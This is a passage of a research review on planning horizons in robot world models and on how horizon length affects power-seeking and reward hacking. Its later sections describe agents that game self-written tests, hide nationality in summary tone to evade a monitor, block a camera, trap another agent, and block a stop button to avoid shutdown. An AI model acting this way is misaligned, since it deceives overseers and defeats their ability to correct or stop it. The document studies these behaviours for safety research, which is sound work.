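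Most of the improvements were small. The researchers compared the trained controller with the hand-tuned one in six trials, pushing the robot sideways three times and twisting it once. The average tracking error fell by 1.3 percent, the largest error after a push by 4.8 percent, and the accumulated error after the pushes by 6.8 percent. One measure of momentum error rose by 1 percent. The robot's settling time after the pushes fell by 31 percent, but this was a drop from 53 to 37 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds for each controller.

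The experiment does not show how much of this came from the terminal weights, because training also changed the stage costs and the model. The terminal cost measures only how closely the robot follows its reference. Increasing its weight makes the planner prioritize finishing each half-completed movement well, but gives it no information about, say, a tool in the next room. This extends the effective horizon much less than a value function trained on a whole job could.

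### Where the length of the horizon still matters

The planning horizon still matters when an agent has a value function. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained DreamerV3 agents to play against another robot arm in simulation. The agents received rewards only for events such as goals and faults, and all had a value function to estimate rewards beyond the imagination horizon. Orsula compared horizons of 10, 25 and 50 steps, or 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second of play.

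The agents then played 20 matches of 15 minutes for each pairing. The table gives the average scores, with the longer horizon's goals first.

| Horizons | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50 against 25 | 3.9 to 2.0 |
| 50 against 10 | 3.6 to 1.8 |
| 25 against 10 | 4.3 to 3.7 |

The agents with longer horizons also learned more steadily. Orsula could not go beyond 50 steps because that already filled the graphics processor's memory.

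The advantage was not proportional to the horizon. The 10-step agent did about as well against the 50-step agent as the 25-step agent did, and lost only narrowly to the 25-step agent. The comparison used one published agent at each length, so chance differences in training may explain part of the result. A longer sequence also gives the actor and critic more simulated steps to learn from in each update, which could help even if looking further ahead did not.

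When an agent plans with a learned model as it acts, a longer horizon can make it perform worse. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that normally plans six steps ahead and, like TD-MPC2, adds a learned value for the final state. On three of four tasks with simulated bodies, its reward fell once the horizon passed a certain length, between 6 and 14 steps. Planning also took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

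Errors in the model are a likely reason. On a task with a running cheetah, the agent's prediction error rose from 1.21 at three steps to 2.74 at seven. Its predictions were more accurate than TD-MPC2's on all four tasks at three steps, but less accurate on all four at 20 steps. The main results come from three training runs per task, with relatively little practice in each.

The air hockey and *HaM-World* results are compatible. A longer plan relies less on the value function but more on the model, so the best length depends on which is less accurate. The air hockey agents also used their horizon only for learning, while the *HaM-World* agent used it to choose each action. Neither experiment supports always using the longest possible horizon. A designer with an imperfect model has good reason to keep H small and improve the value function. The machine's effective horizon would still be long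 even though its planning horizon is short.

### What performance tests can show about reach

To show that a machine accounts for consequences beyond its planning horizon, a performance test must use a non-greedy task whose benefit arrives after the plan ends, and compare the same planner with and without its terminal cost. Success on a long task is not enough, since replanning alone can sometimes achieve it. The rod experiment met both requirements. An average over easy tasks would miss the difference that the terminal cost makes. For example, Dreamer and PlaNet had nearly equal scores on walking.

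Testers could also measure a machine's effective horizon. In the earlier example of a robot that can take a small reward now or fetch a tool for a larger one, they could move the tool further away until the robot stopped fetching it. The longest delay the robot accepted would be only a lower bound on its effective horizon, because the robot might wait longer for a larger reward.

Failing a test of how far ahead a machine can plan is weaker evidence than passing one, because a small software change may be enough for the machine to pass. The original TwoRoom planner's world model already contained the information needed to reach distant goals, but a test of the planner might have suggested that it couldn't handle them. Singh made that information usable with a new score and a four-core laptop, without retraining the model. Even without such a change, a machine may do better in surroundings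 closer to its training, as the robot arm did when the rod was at a familiar angle.

None of these experiments directly tests for harmful aims. The agents earned reward for walking, winning games or reaching a target, and they had no chance to disable an off switch or take control of resources that people needed. The arm accepted a higher cost at first to get past a rod. Whether it would do the same to keep itself running depends on its cost function and on whether it has learned that such an action is possible. To find out, researchers would have to include an off switch in the task and record what the machine does with it at each horizon.

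## Experiments on harder physical tasks

A physical task can be hard because the machine moves quickly, the job takes a long time, or the machine must first move away from its goal. Not all of these difficulties require the machine to consider distant consequences. When a task did require this, designers in 2026 mostly kept the planning horizon H short and added a component above the planner to give it nearer targets.

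### Fast bodies, long jobs and detours

Fast movement mainly requires good sensing and quick correction. The dancing humanoid had to plan far enough ahead to cover a single dance movement, however long the dance was. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Quantized World Model*, tested a simulated two-legged walker that had to match a pose from 50 steps later in a recorded walk. Their system succeeded in 22 percent of trials with camera images alone, and in 97.3 percent when its controller also received readings from the body's own sensors. The planning method was the same in both cases. The same readings did not help DINO-WM, a single-layer planner, which stayed at about 12 percent.

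A robot can finish a long job by making short plans and replanning, as long as every plan brings it closer to its goal. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured when replanning stops being enough. Their simulated arm planned five steps ahead on 16 tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of manipulation problems. To rule out bad predictions as a cause of failure, they replaced the learned world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. The arm then succeeded 92 percent of the time with targets five steps away, but only 41 percent with targets 20 steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40 percent of the time at 20 steps.

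The planner ranked plans by how close their simulated states came to the target. This ranking works badly on non-greedy tasks such as grasping. Good and bad plans can also end at about the same distance from a distant target. Making the learned model 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not let the planner use more distant targets.

A longer horizon and subgoals both helped. Given only a picture of the finished task, the arm succeeded in 30 percent of episodes with a five-step horizon and 52 percent with a 30-step horizon, which took six times as much computation. It succeeded in 76 percent with a five-step horizon and subgoals five steps apart, taken from an expert demonstration. A non-greedy task therefore needs a longer effective horizon, but subgoals can provide it without increasing H.

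### Planning in two layers

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, a system that produces its own subgoals. It has a lower world model that predicts the result of a single small movement and an upper one that predicts the result of a longer stretch of movement. Both represent a scene with the same kind of embedding, so the lower model can use the upper model's predictions directly as targets.

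For a robot arm, the researchers trained these models on about 130 hours of recorded robot movement, without rewards or task labels. To train the upper model, they took segments of at most four seconds and chose three moments from each, picking the middle one at random. A network compressed all the movements between each chosen moment and the next into a macro-action, a list of four numbers. The upper model learned to predict the next chosen moment from the current scene and the macro-action.

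The system needs a picture of the finished scene for each job. The upper layer searches for two macro-actions that should bring the scene as close as possible to that picture. The scene it predicts after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal. The lower layer then searches for two small movements that bring the scene close to the subgoal, and the arm makes the first one. After every movement, the system takes a new picture and both layers plan again, so the subgoal can change before the arm reaches it.

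The researchers compared HWM with a single-layer planner that used the same lower model but planned six movements ahead instead of two. Both had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, a non-greedy task because the arm must go to the object before the destination. In 50 trials with a cup, HWM succeeded in 70 percent and the single-layer planner in none. With a box, HWM succeeded in 60 percent and the single-layer planner again in none. On drawers, HWM succeeded in 70 percent of trials and the single-layer planner in 30 percent, managing only drawers that needed a straight push or pull.

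In a further test, the researchers gave the single-layer planner a picture of the grasp as an intermediate target, and it succeeded in 80 percent of trials with both objects. This helps explain the difference. The planner's world model could already predict the necessary movements, but the planner could not find the intermediate step by itself.

HWM also did better on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The researchers took the start and goal from points 25, 50 or 75 steps apart in a recording. They lengthened the single-layer planner's horizon as the distance grew, but kept HWM's lower layer at 25 steps.

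| Steps to goal | Single-layer horizon | Single-layer success | HWM lower-layer horizon | HWM success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 84% | 25 | 89% |
| 50 | 50 | 55% | 25 | 78% |
| 75 | 75 | 17% | 25 | 61% |

At 75 steps, HWM succeeded more than three times as often as the other system, although its lower layer planned only one-third as far ahead. Someone who inspected only that layer, which controls movement, would wrongly conclude that HWM was the system that planned less far ahead.

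The robot arm's upper layer planned only two macro-actions at a time, which had covered at most four seconds in training. For anything later, the system relied on the goal picture and replanning. But an upper layer can plan further ahead than the length of its training segments. In a simulated maze, the researchers trained the upper model on 60-step segments and then had it plan up to 470 steps ahead, while the lower layer planned 10 steps ahead. On the longest routes, the two-layer system succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a single-layer planner.

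An extra layer does not always help. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added one to LeWorldModel, the type of world model that Singh used in TwoRoom. Without the extra layer, success on Push-T fell from 94.0 percent at 25 steps to 52.7 percent at 50 and 18.0 percent at 75. A simple version of the layer did not prevent this decline, and it made planning worse until the researchers changed the planner's search method. At 25 steps, the best version planned only one macro-action ahead, so it hardly used the upper layer to look further ahead.

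One reason may be that a single embedding has to serve both layers. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gave each layer its own embedding and tested this in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, whose legs move much faster than its body travels. The upper layers' embeddings lost most of the detail about the legs but kept the robot's position. A single-layer planner reached the goal in 18 percent of trials, and a three-layer planner in 73 percent.

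Part of that gain came from a better way of scoring plans. When Zhang and colleagues kept a single layer of planning but measured distance to the goal with an upper layer's embedding, success reached 31 percent at best. Planning in several layers accounted for most of the improvement. With a fourth layer, success fell to 63 percent.

Even the three-layer version did badly on Push-T. Training an upper layer requires long recordings, and many Push-T recordings were too short, so the three-layer model could learn from only 58 percent of the movements available to the single-layer one. Zhang and colleagues also tested a two-layer version on videos of real robots, comparing its planned movements with those of a human operator. They have not yet used it to control a physical robot.

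### Other sources of subgoals

In PILOT, a video model determines how far ahead the system looks by generating six images for the arm to pursue in turn. The model generates them from a written instruction and a picture of the current scene. The arm makes two movements toward each image, for 12 in all. Liu and colleagues adapted the model to their robot with 40 demonstrations, 10 for each of four pick-and-place jobs.

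PILOT succeeded in 68.8 percent of 80 trials. With the same two-step horizon and a real photograph of the finished job, but no subgoals, the planner never succeeded. Liu and colleagues also trained a second network on the same demonstrations to suggest movements as a starting point for the search. This network completed only 13.8 percent of the trials by itself, and PILOT still succeeded in 55 percent without its suggestions. The subgoals therefore helped more than the suggestions did. The subgoals were not ideal, however. On long Push-T tasks in simulation, PILOT succeeded in 53 percent of trials, and replacing its subgoals with frames from an expert's recording raised this by 30 percentage points.

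*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds subgoals in old recordings. It links consecutive frames within a recording, and frames from different recordings that look nearly the same, to make a map of situations the machine can move between. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds a route to the goal, and the planner aims for a frame a few links along it, so the map determines how far ahead the system looks.

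The researchers did not retrain the world model. They built the map for one maze in 51 seconds. With the map, success in that maze rose from 13 to 85 percent for goals 200 steps away. In a larger maze with goals 400 steps away, it rose from 8 to 87 percent. The planner could also connect places that no single recording had joined. When the start and the goal came from different recordings of the smaller maze, it succeeded in 95 percent of trials, compared with 39 percent without the map.

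Pushing an object needs a more careful route, because two frames may look alike even though the block is in a slightly different position and no recorded push connects them. For Push-T, Sakib and colleagues increased the penalty for jumps between recordings, chose closer subgoals and cut the lower layer's horizon to 10 steps. With goals 150 steps away, their planner succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the original planner.

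Graph Anchors reached 39 percent on a task that involved picking up a cube, partly because some attempts never made contact with the cube. A map can contain only recorded frames, and a route through them does not help if the lower layer cannot grasp the cube.

*Beyond a Single Latent Space* (Zhao, Yue et al., 2026) introduces Dual-WM, which has an upper world model with its own embedding and macro-actions that sets the range of the plan. The lower layer plans toward the upper model's subgoals for a fixed number of rounds, then directly toward the goal to get the final details right. Across five simulated tasks with goals 100 steps away, Dual-WM succeeded in an average of 69.5 percent of trials, compared with 38.6 percent for LeWorldModel.

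Zhao and colleagues also ran Dual-WM without its upper layer, which plans a route. At 100 steps, this reduced success by 24 percentage points in TwoRoom and 21.5 in Push-T, but by only 4 on a simple task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target.

The system that Xu and colleagues tested on a physical arm had the longest plan in this group. The arm had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one rod to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, the shortest solution can take 15 moves. The puzzle is non-greedy because small disks have to go to the wrong rod before the large ones can move.

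Xu and colleagues grouped images from earlier play by which situations the arm's controller could reach in a limited number of actions. Their program then searched for the shortest sequence of groups leading to the goal. It found a plan in under a second, and the arm took about five minutes to carry it out. The arm completed the puzzle in all 18 trials, using one plan per trial. Its controller aimed only for the next situation in the sequence, so the search over groups determined how far ahead the system looked.

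By comparison, V-JEPA 2-AC, a single-layer planner, could not complete even one move of the puzzle. With six hand-picked pictures as subgoals for every move, it made 94 percent of the possible progress on single moves but only 27 percent on the full puzzle. The subgoals made each move much easier to plan, but carrying out 15 moves in a row remained difficult.

### LeCun's fixed costs

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed machines that plan at several time scales, and H-JEPA, which LeCun co-authored, follows this idea. LeCun aims to make such machines safe through the cost functions they minimize, not by limiting how far ahead they plan.

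Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost with two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a violation of a built-in rule of behavior. Engineers write it, and training cannot change it. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, which makes it a value function. The machine's ultimate goal is to minimize its intrinsic cost over the long run, so its long effective horizon is deliberate.

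LeCun fixes the intrinsic cost because learning might otherwise make the machine's behavior drift in a bad direction. In later talks, he has called such built-in costs guardrails. They have clear advantages over a horizon limit. Engineers can read a cost they wrote themselves, and the planner applies it to every plan it considers, however long. For example, a high cost for moving fast near a person counts against any plan that includes it, whether the plan covers one second or one hour. A machine with such costs could also do long jobs that a strict limit on its effective horizon would prevent.

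However, the planner applies these costs to predicted situations, so it may miss a violation that its world model fails to predict. The critic's estimates can also be wrong, even if the cost they estimate never changes. A large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh any penalty. Engineers also have to choose the right costs, because a machine that minimizes damage to itself over the long run has a reason to resist people who want to dismantle it.

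In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) describes another way the costs could lose their influence. The machine can use the results of its planning to train a policy, which then chooses actions directly. When the machine acts this way, it does not first compare possible plans against the fixed costs, so their effect depends on what the policy learned from earlier planning.

The experiments with H-JEPA tested the hierarchy without the safeguards. The planner scored its plans only by distance to a goal or subgoal, with no intrinsic cost for harm and no critic. The experiments are good evidence that layers can extend a machine's effective horizon, but they did not test whether fixed costs would keep such a machine safe.

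### What keeps simulated plans short

Prediction errors are one reason designers keep H small. Zhao and colleagues use a standard bound on how these errors grow. Suppose that a model adds an error of at most ε at every step and that each step multiplies the existing error by at most L. After h steps, the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^{h−1})

If L is 1.2, the bound is 7.4ε after five steps and 187ε after 20. An upper model that covers five steps at a time needs only four predictions to cover 20 steps. If its ε and L were the same, its bound would be 5.4ε.

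In practice, an upper model may make a larger error in each prediction. HWM compared its two models on recordings of robot arms. The lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. This supports using each layer for a different range instead of replacing the lower layer.

The other main difficulty with longer plans is search. A planner with five possible actions at each step has 3,125 possible plans over five steps, but about 95 trillion over 20. If an upper layer chooses among five macro-actions that each cover five steps, it has only 625 plans to consider over the same 20 steps. Planners that search by sampling also need more samples for a longer plan, or they get a worse result.

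A more thorough search can also make prediction errors more harmful. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner working inside a learned model searches for the model's errors and may choose a plan that looks excellent in simulation but is impossible or unsafe in reality. The paper also argues that world models make long plans practical by changing the unit of planning, not by simulating more small steps.

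Larger models and better training can relax these limits to some extent. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes single-layer planners with up to 8 billion parameters that worked without subgoals. In one simulated task, an arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance. Larger models were not reliably better at this when they were trained to predict only two steps in a row from their own output. With training on 10 steps, success improved steadily with training compute, although models below 300 million parameters still left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

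Alrasheed and colleagues made their model larger but kept the planner's horizon at five steps, while Zholus and colleagues allowed the horizon to vary for harder tasks, so their findings do not contradict each other. On a real arm, Zholus and colleagues' largest model succeeded in 67 percent of grasps, 50 percent of lifts and 27 percent of pick-and-place trials. Planning took several seconds even with several graphics processors, so simulating every small movement still took a lot of computation.

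Giving distant rewards less weight can also help regardless of computing power. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), Lefebvre and Durand studied the choice of discount factor, γ, when an agent learns from limited data. A lower γ makes the agent ignore some rewards that matter, but also makes it less sensitive to chance patterns in the data. Their results suggest that a shorter outlook can be better, especially when the agent cannot observe everything relevant about its situation.

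This finding applies to the effective horizon, whereas prediction errors and the computation needed for search mainly limit how many small steps a planner simulates. Designers can reduce that computation with macro-actions, maps or subgoals, and the machine still takes distant outcomes into account. But a robot in a cluttered house cannot see inside every cupboard, and its long-range estimates may not be of much use until it has more data or better sensors.

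### Tasks that last for hours

None of these systems worked on a physical task for an hour. The longest plan on a real arm was the five-minute Tower of Hanoi plan. In simulation, success generally fell as goals became more distant. For example, Dual-WM's success rate on Push-T was 98 percent for goals 25 steps away, 86 percent at 50 steps, 62 percent at 75 and 41 percent at 100.

The Tower of Hanoi also shows that planning hours ahead need not take much computation. Four disks have only 81 legal arrangements, and eight have 6,561. Moving a stack of eight takes 255 moves, which would take 85 minutes at roughly the arm's pace of 20 seconds a move, but a computer can search all 6,561 arrangements almost instantly. An upper layer can therefore plan hours ahead when it has a compact and accurate description of the job. A kitchen or a building site is much harder to describe this way, though a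 person could write a list of subgoals, as a language model does in some commercial robots.

Carrying out such a plan may be harder than making it. Xu and colleagues also tested π0.5, a network that turns images and written instructions directly into movements. After training on complete expert solutions, it performed single moves of the puzzle perfectly but made 23 percent of the possible progress on the full 15 moves. If a robot had a 97 percent chance of completing each five-minute part of a job and could not recover from a failure, it would finish a one-hour job 69 percent of the time and an eight-hour job 5 percent.

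Unreliable hands currently limit long physical jobs more than short planning horizons do. This limit weakens as robots become more dependable or learn to recover from mistakes, and a cap on H would not replace it. The robot arms in HWM and PILOT both planned two small movements ahead, so capping the lower layer at two steps would not have changed either result.

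## Experiments on power-seeking and reward hacking at different horizons

Most experiments on planning horizons measure performance, but two groups of researchers have studied how an agent's horizon affects unwanted behavior, both in small simulated worlds. One group calculated how useful each position in a maze is to short-sighted and far-sighted agents. The other trained agents that had a chance to cheat, and varied the time horizon used in training.

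### Power in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) used POWER, the measure from the power-seeking theorems, to study an agent in a maze of 31 cells. At each step, the agent stays put or moves to a neighboring cell. Each reward function gives every cell a random reward between 0 and 1. A cell's POWER reflects how well an agent starting there does on average across the reward functions, if it follows the best policy for each one.

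The researchers repeated this with discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99. At 0.01, the agent values almost nothing beyond the next reward, so POWER depends on how many cells it can reach in one step. POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it is about the same at every junction. As the discount factor rises, the distance to the rest of the maze matters more. For example, a far-sighted agent has more POWER at a junction within seven steps of every cell than at one that is at least ten steps from the bottom right corner. At high discount factors, POWER is highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze instead of at many scattered junctions. The same change occurred in a larger, irregular grid of 220 cells.

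The colors in the researchers' animation mark the highest and lowest values at each discount factor, so they don't show that the differences in POWER between cells shrink as γ approaches 1. When γ is close to 0, the definition gives a POWER of about 0.67 at a dead end, where the agent has two options, and 0.80 at a junction with four. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 31/32, or about 0.97, in every cell, because the agent has time to reach the best cell from anywhere. Fewer positions stand out for a far-sighted agent, and it also gains less by holding one of them. The differences would not level out this way if the agent could be trapped or switched off, because some positions would permanently cut it off from the best outcomes.

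### Two agents in the same maze

Harris and simonsdsuo then added a second agent. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful machine that learns much faster. H first learned the best policy for each of its reward functions while A moved at random. The researchers then froze H's policies and let A learn the best response to each one. The two agents' reward functions were unrelated.

The researchers calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions. A negative correlation between the two POWER values means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

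| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents block each other | −0.45 | −0.45 |

When agents could share a cell, far-sighted agents were less in conflict than short-sighted ones. Blocking agents from sharing a cell reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lose options when they stand next to each other, but increased it between far-sighted agents. With blocking, the correlation was the same at both discount factors, so these figures do not show that a shorter horizon reduces conflict overall.

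A longer horizon did make one hostile tactic, trapping H, valuable to A. With γ at 0.99, A had the most POWER when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was two steps away from being able to block the exit. Harris and simonsdsuo say this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised them, but they did not publish the data for values between 0.9 and 0.99. A reward ten steps away keeps 35 percent of its value at γ = 0.9 and 90 percent at 0.99, so trapping H for a long time is worth much more to A at 0.99.

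POWER measures how useful it would be to have this option, not how often A would use it. A also had to give up some freedom of movement to stand in the mouth of the corridor. The conflict in the maze results partly from its unusual rewards, which depend on where both agents are. Whenever A moves, H's reward for every cell changes, even if A is far away. H also never adapts to A, because H's policies are frozen.

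The correlation between the agents' POWER depended more on how similar their goals were than on how far ahead they planned. On a 3 × 3 grid, it was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated, zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2, and 1 when their goals were identical.

The researchers varied γ and calculated optimal policies with no planning horizon H, so none of this tests a cap on simulated steps. Harris and simonsdsuo say they based their conclusions on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study.

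### Training one step at a time

The experiments in *MONA* bear more directly on safety because they show what trained agents do. They examine reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action makes a later exploit possible, so judging each action separately may not reveal the problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA instead trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

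r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, a judgment of how much the action will help later.

This is a one-step planner with approval as its terminal value. If approval equaled the optimal value of the next state, the one-step limit would have no effect, as with any exact terminal value, and the agent would learn any exploit that increases reward. The protection comes from using an overseer's judgment instead of a value function learned from outcomes.

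The first of the three test environments is the programming task described earlier, in which a language model writes tests and then a program to pass them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, the MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on separate tests that they had not written.

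In the second environment, a language model summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicts the correct answer 70 percent of the time and nationality predicts it every time. The agent scores 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Agents trained with MONA scored close to this limit. Ordinary agents exceeded it while hardly ever triggering the monitor, because they had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed an applicant from Welsh to English, the summary made the same finances sound worse.

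The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. But each box earns a reward, so the agent can get more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from data the MONA researchers released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

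To test whether MONA succeeded only because its agents never discovered the exploit, the researchers started one set of agents with a policy that always cheated. Training with MONA replaced the cheating with the intended behavior.

### A direct test of the horizon

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers also varied how many steps the agent optimized over, from 1 to the full 50. They calculated its choices with the same kind of recursion used in Holtman's short-time-horizon agent.

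With accurate approval, the agent behaved well at a horizon of one step. As the horizon grew, it cheated first from the starting positions where the exploit took the fewest steps, and eventually from every starting position. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons failed to finish the task. A longer horizon compensated for these errors, until it was long enough to include the benefit of blocking the camera. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, puts the safe range of horizons with noisy approval at roughly 5 to 15 steps in an interview by Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*.

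One version had no approval, which made it a plain horizon limit with no terminal value. The agent then needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but cheated less than with very noisy approval. This directly supports Holtman's argument, since a plain cap prevented an exploit that took longer than the horizon. However, a cap that is too short also stops the agent from doing its job.

The safe range depended on the exploit. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could plan further ahead without cheating. In this grid, the researchers could try every horizon and see where the cheating began. The designer of a household robot would not know every exploit in advance, and *MONA* recommends a conservative estimate. If the quickest exploit takes less time than the job, any horizon long enough for the job will also leave room for the exploit, unless approval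 or something else guides the robot.

### When an overseer's approval is safe

The exploit can return if an overseer judges actions by their results. The researchers tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the language model, which made the loan decision, and using that decision's score as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone because this led the frozen model to make better-scoring decisions. Training still covered only one step at a time, but the approval contained information about the outcome.

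*MONA* ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the job themselves. They can allow more ingenuity by judging how useful an action looks if the agent will do the rest. A prediction market is riskier because traders may notice the hidden information about nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying how the agent will get it. If the overseer lets the task finish and bases approval on the final reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

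Approval works as a safeguard if the overseer either doesn't foresee the extra reward or sees that the agent would get it in a bad way. Filan points out that the danger arises when the overseer foresees a good result but not the bad means of achieving it. For example, a manager might approve hiring a contractor who reliably meets targets, without knowing that the contractor breaks the law to meet them. Lindner thinks such cases are less likely than the other two, but agrees that they would defeat the method.

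The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. A robot that gets approval for a tidy room could push everything under the bed in one step. *MONA* recommends making each step small enough for people to judge and using other methods against single-step exploits.

### What short-sighted training costs

MONA did better on the hidden programming tests, but that does not mean it will usually improve performance. The researchers designed the task so that the exploit earning the most reward made the programs worse. They also told the language model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn. When the reward function is accurate, ordinary training can find good strategies that an overseer would not recognize.

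*MONA* gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to top players. An overseer would probably not have rewarded it. Filan is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests measuring the loss in performance by training a Go program with approval from a good amateur player and seeing how far it surpasses that player. Lindner liked the proposal and expects such a program could become much better than its overseer.

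The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct. With robots, no person can approve 50 movements a second, so developers would need to judge longer stretches of behavior or train a model to predict people's approval. Such a model is itself a learned value function, though it would be trained on people's judgments instead of outcomes.

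Heath tested learned approval in Camera Dropbox. The approval was one model's estimate of the probability of intended behavior minus another model's estimate of the probability of cheating. The best agent never cheated but completed the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. With longer training, an agent might become useful or might learn to exploit the learned approval.

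### Planning inside a network

MONA changes what an agent has an incentive to learn, but does not limit what its network can compute. Its developers note that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though they are trained to predict one short piece of text at a time. Similarly, a network that outputs one movement at a time may learn to prepare for much later ones.

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with no separate world model or search program. The network processes the board three times per move and carries a memory from one move to the next. Earlier researchers had found that it solves more puzzles when given extra time to compute, but this could have had causes other than planning.

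Bush and colleagues used three steps to look for a plan in the network's activity. First, they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's activity at each square of the board. One set predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about the agent's future moves that was not easy to read from the board.

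Next, they watched these predictions change as the network computed. The predicted moves formed connected paths between boxes and targets, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path ran into an obstacle, the network replaced it with a longer one. Finally, the researchers altered the activity that represented the plan, and the agent followed the altered plan. They needed this last step to test whether the agent used the plan, because a probe can find information that a network contains but never uses.

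Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism in a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found 59 channels, or groups of activations, that stored the paths of the boxes and the agent. Some predicted moves more than ten steps ahead, up to the end of the episode. Erasing the memory in these channels at each step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for 37 other channels.

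The network's weights extend a path one square at a time. When a wall or other obstacle blocks the path, the network cuts back the last part and tries another way. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned model of how the puzzle works. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. This small change lengthened its plans without any change to an explicit horizon.

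A cap on H would have no effect on this network, because it has no planner. A cap could also fail to limit a robot whose planner simulates three steps and then uses a trained policy or value function, because the trained network might have learned a much longer plan even though the planner stays within the cap. Regularly erasing the network's memory would be a more relevant restriction, but it would also remove information the robot needs, such as where it left a tool.

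These findings do not show that robot controllers plan in this way. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible, the rules involve no chance, and each square has a matching place in the network, so plans are unusually easy to find there. An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), did not find where the network represents the value of a plan, so it is less clear how the network compares plans. In a robot that learns from camera images, researchers might not know what to look for, so failing to find a plan would be weak evidence that there was none.

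### The missing experiment

None of these experiments separately varies the planning horizon H, the terminal value and the discount factor γ in a physical task where the reward for avoiding shutdown comes late. A simple experiment of this kind would need only a simulated robot and a stop button.

Suppose a robot plans ten times a second and earns one unit of reward for each step it works. After 60 seconds, a person will press its stop button, and it will earn nothing more. The robot's only chance to prevent this is to spend the first five seconds pushing a crate in front of the button, which would let it work indefinitely. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, moving the crate loses the robot 39.5 units of discounted reward and gains it only 0.24 from work after the first minute. With γ at 0.999, it loses 48.8 units and gains 549. The table shows what an ideal planner would do.

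| H | Terminal value | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | zero | leaves button alone | leaves button alone |
| 0.5 s | exact | leaves button alone | blocks button |
| 80 s | zero | leaves button alone | blocks button |
| 80 s | exact | leaves button alone | blocks button |

The experiment would measure how far trained planners depart from these predictions, if at all. Researchers could train several terminal value functions, each counting rewards over a different number of steps. If only the total range matters, a planner that simulates 10 steps and uses a value function covering the next 690 should block the button as often as one that simulates 690 steps and uses a value function covering the next 10. If the first planner blocks it less often, a cap on H offers some protection in practice, at least until further training improves that planner's value function.

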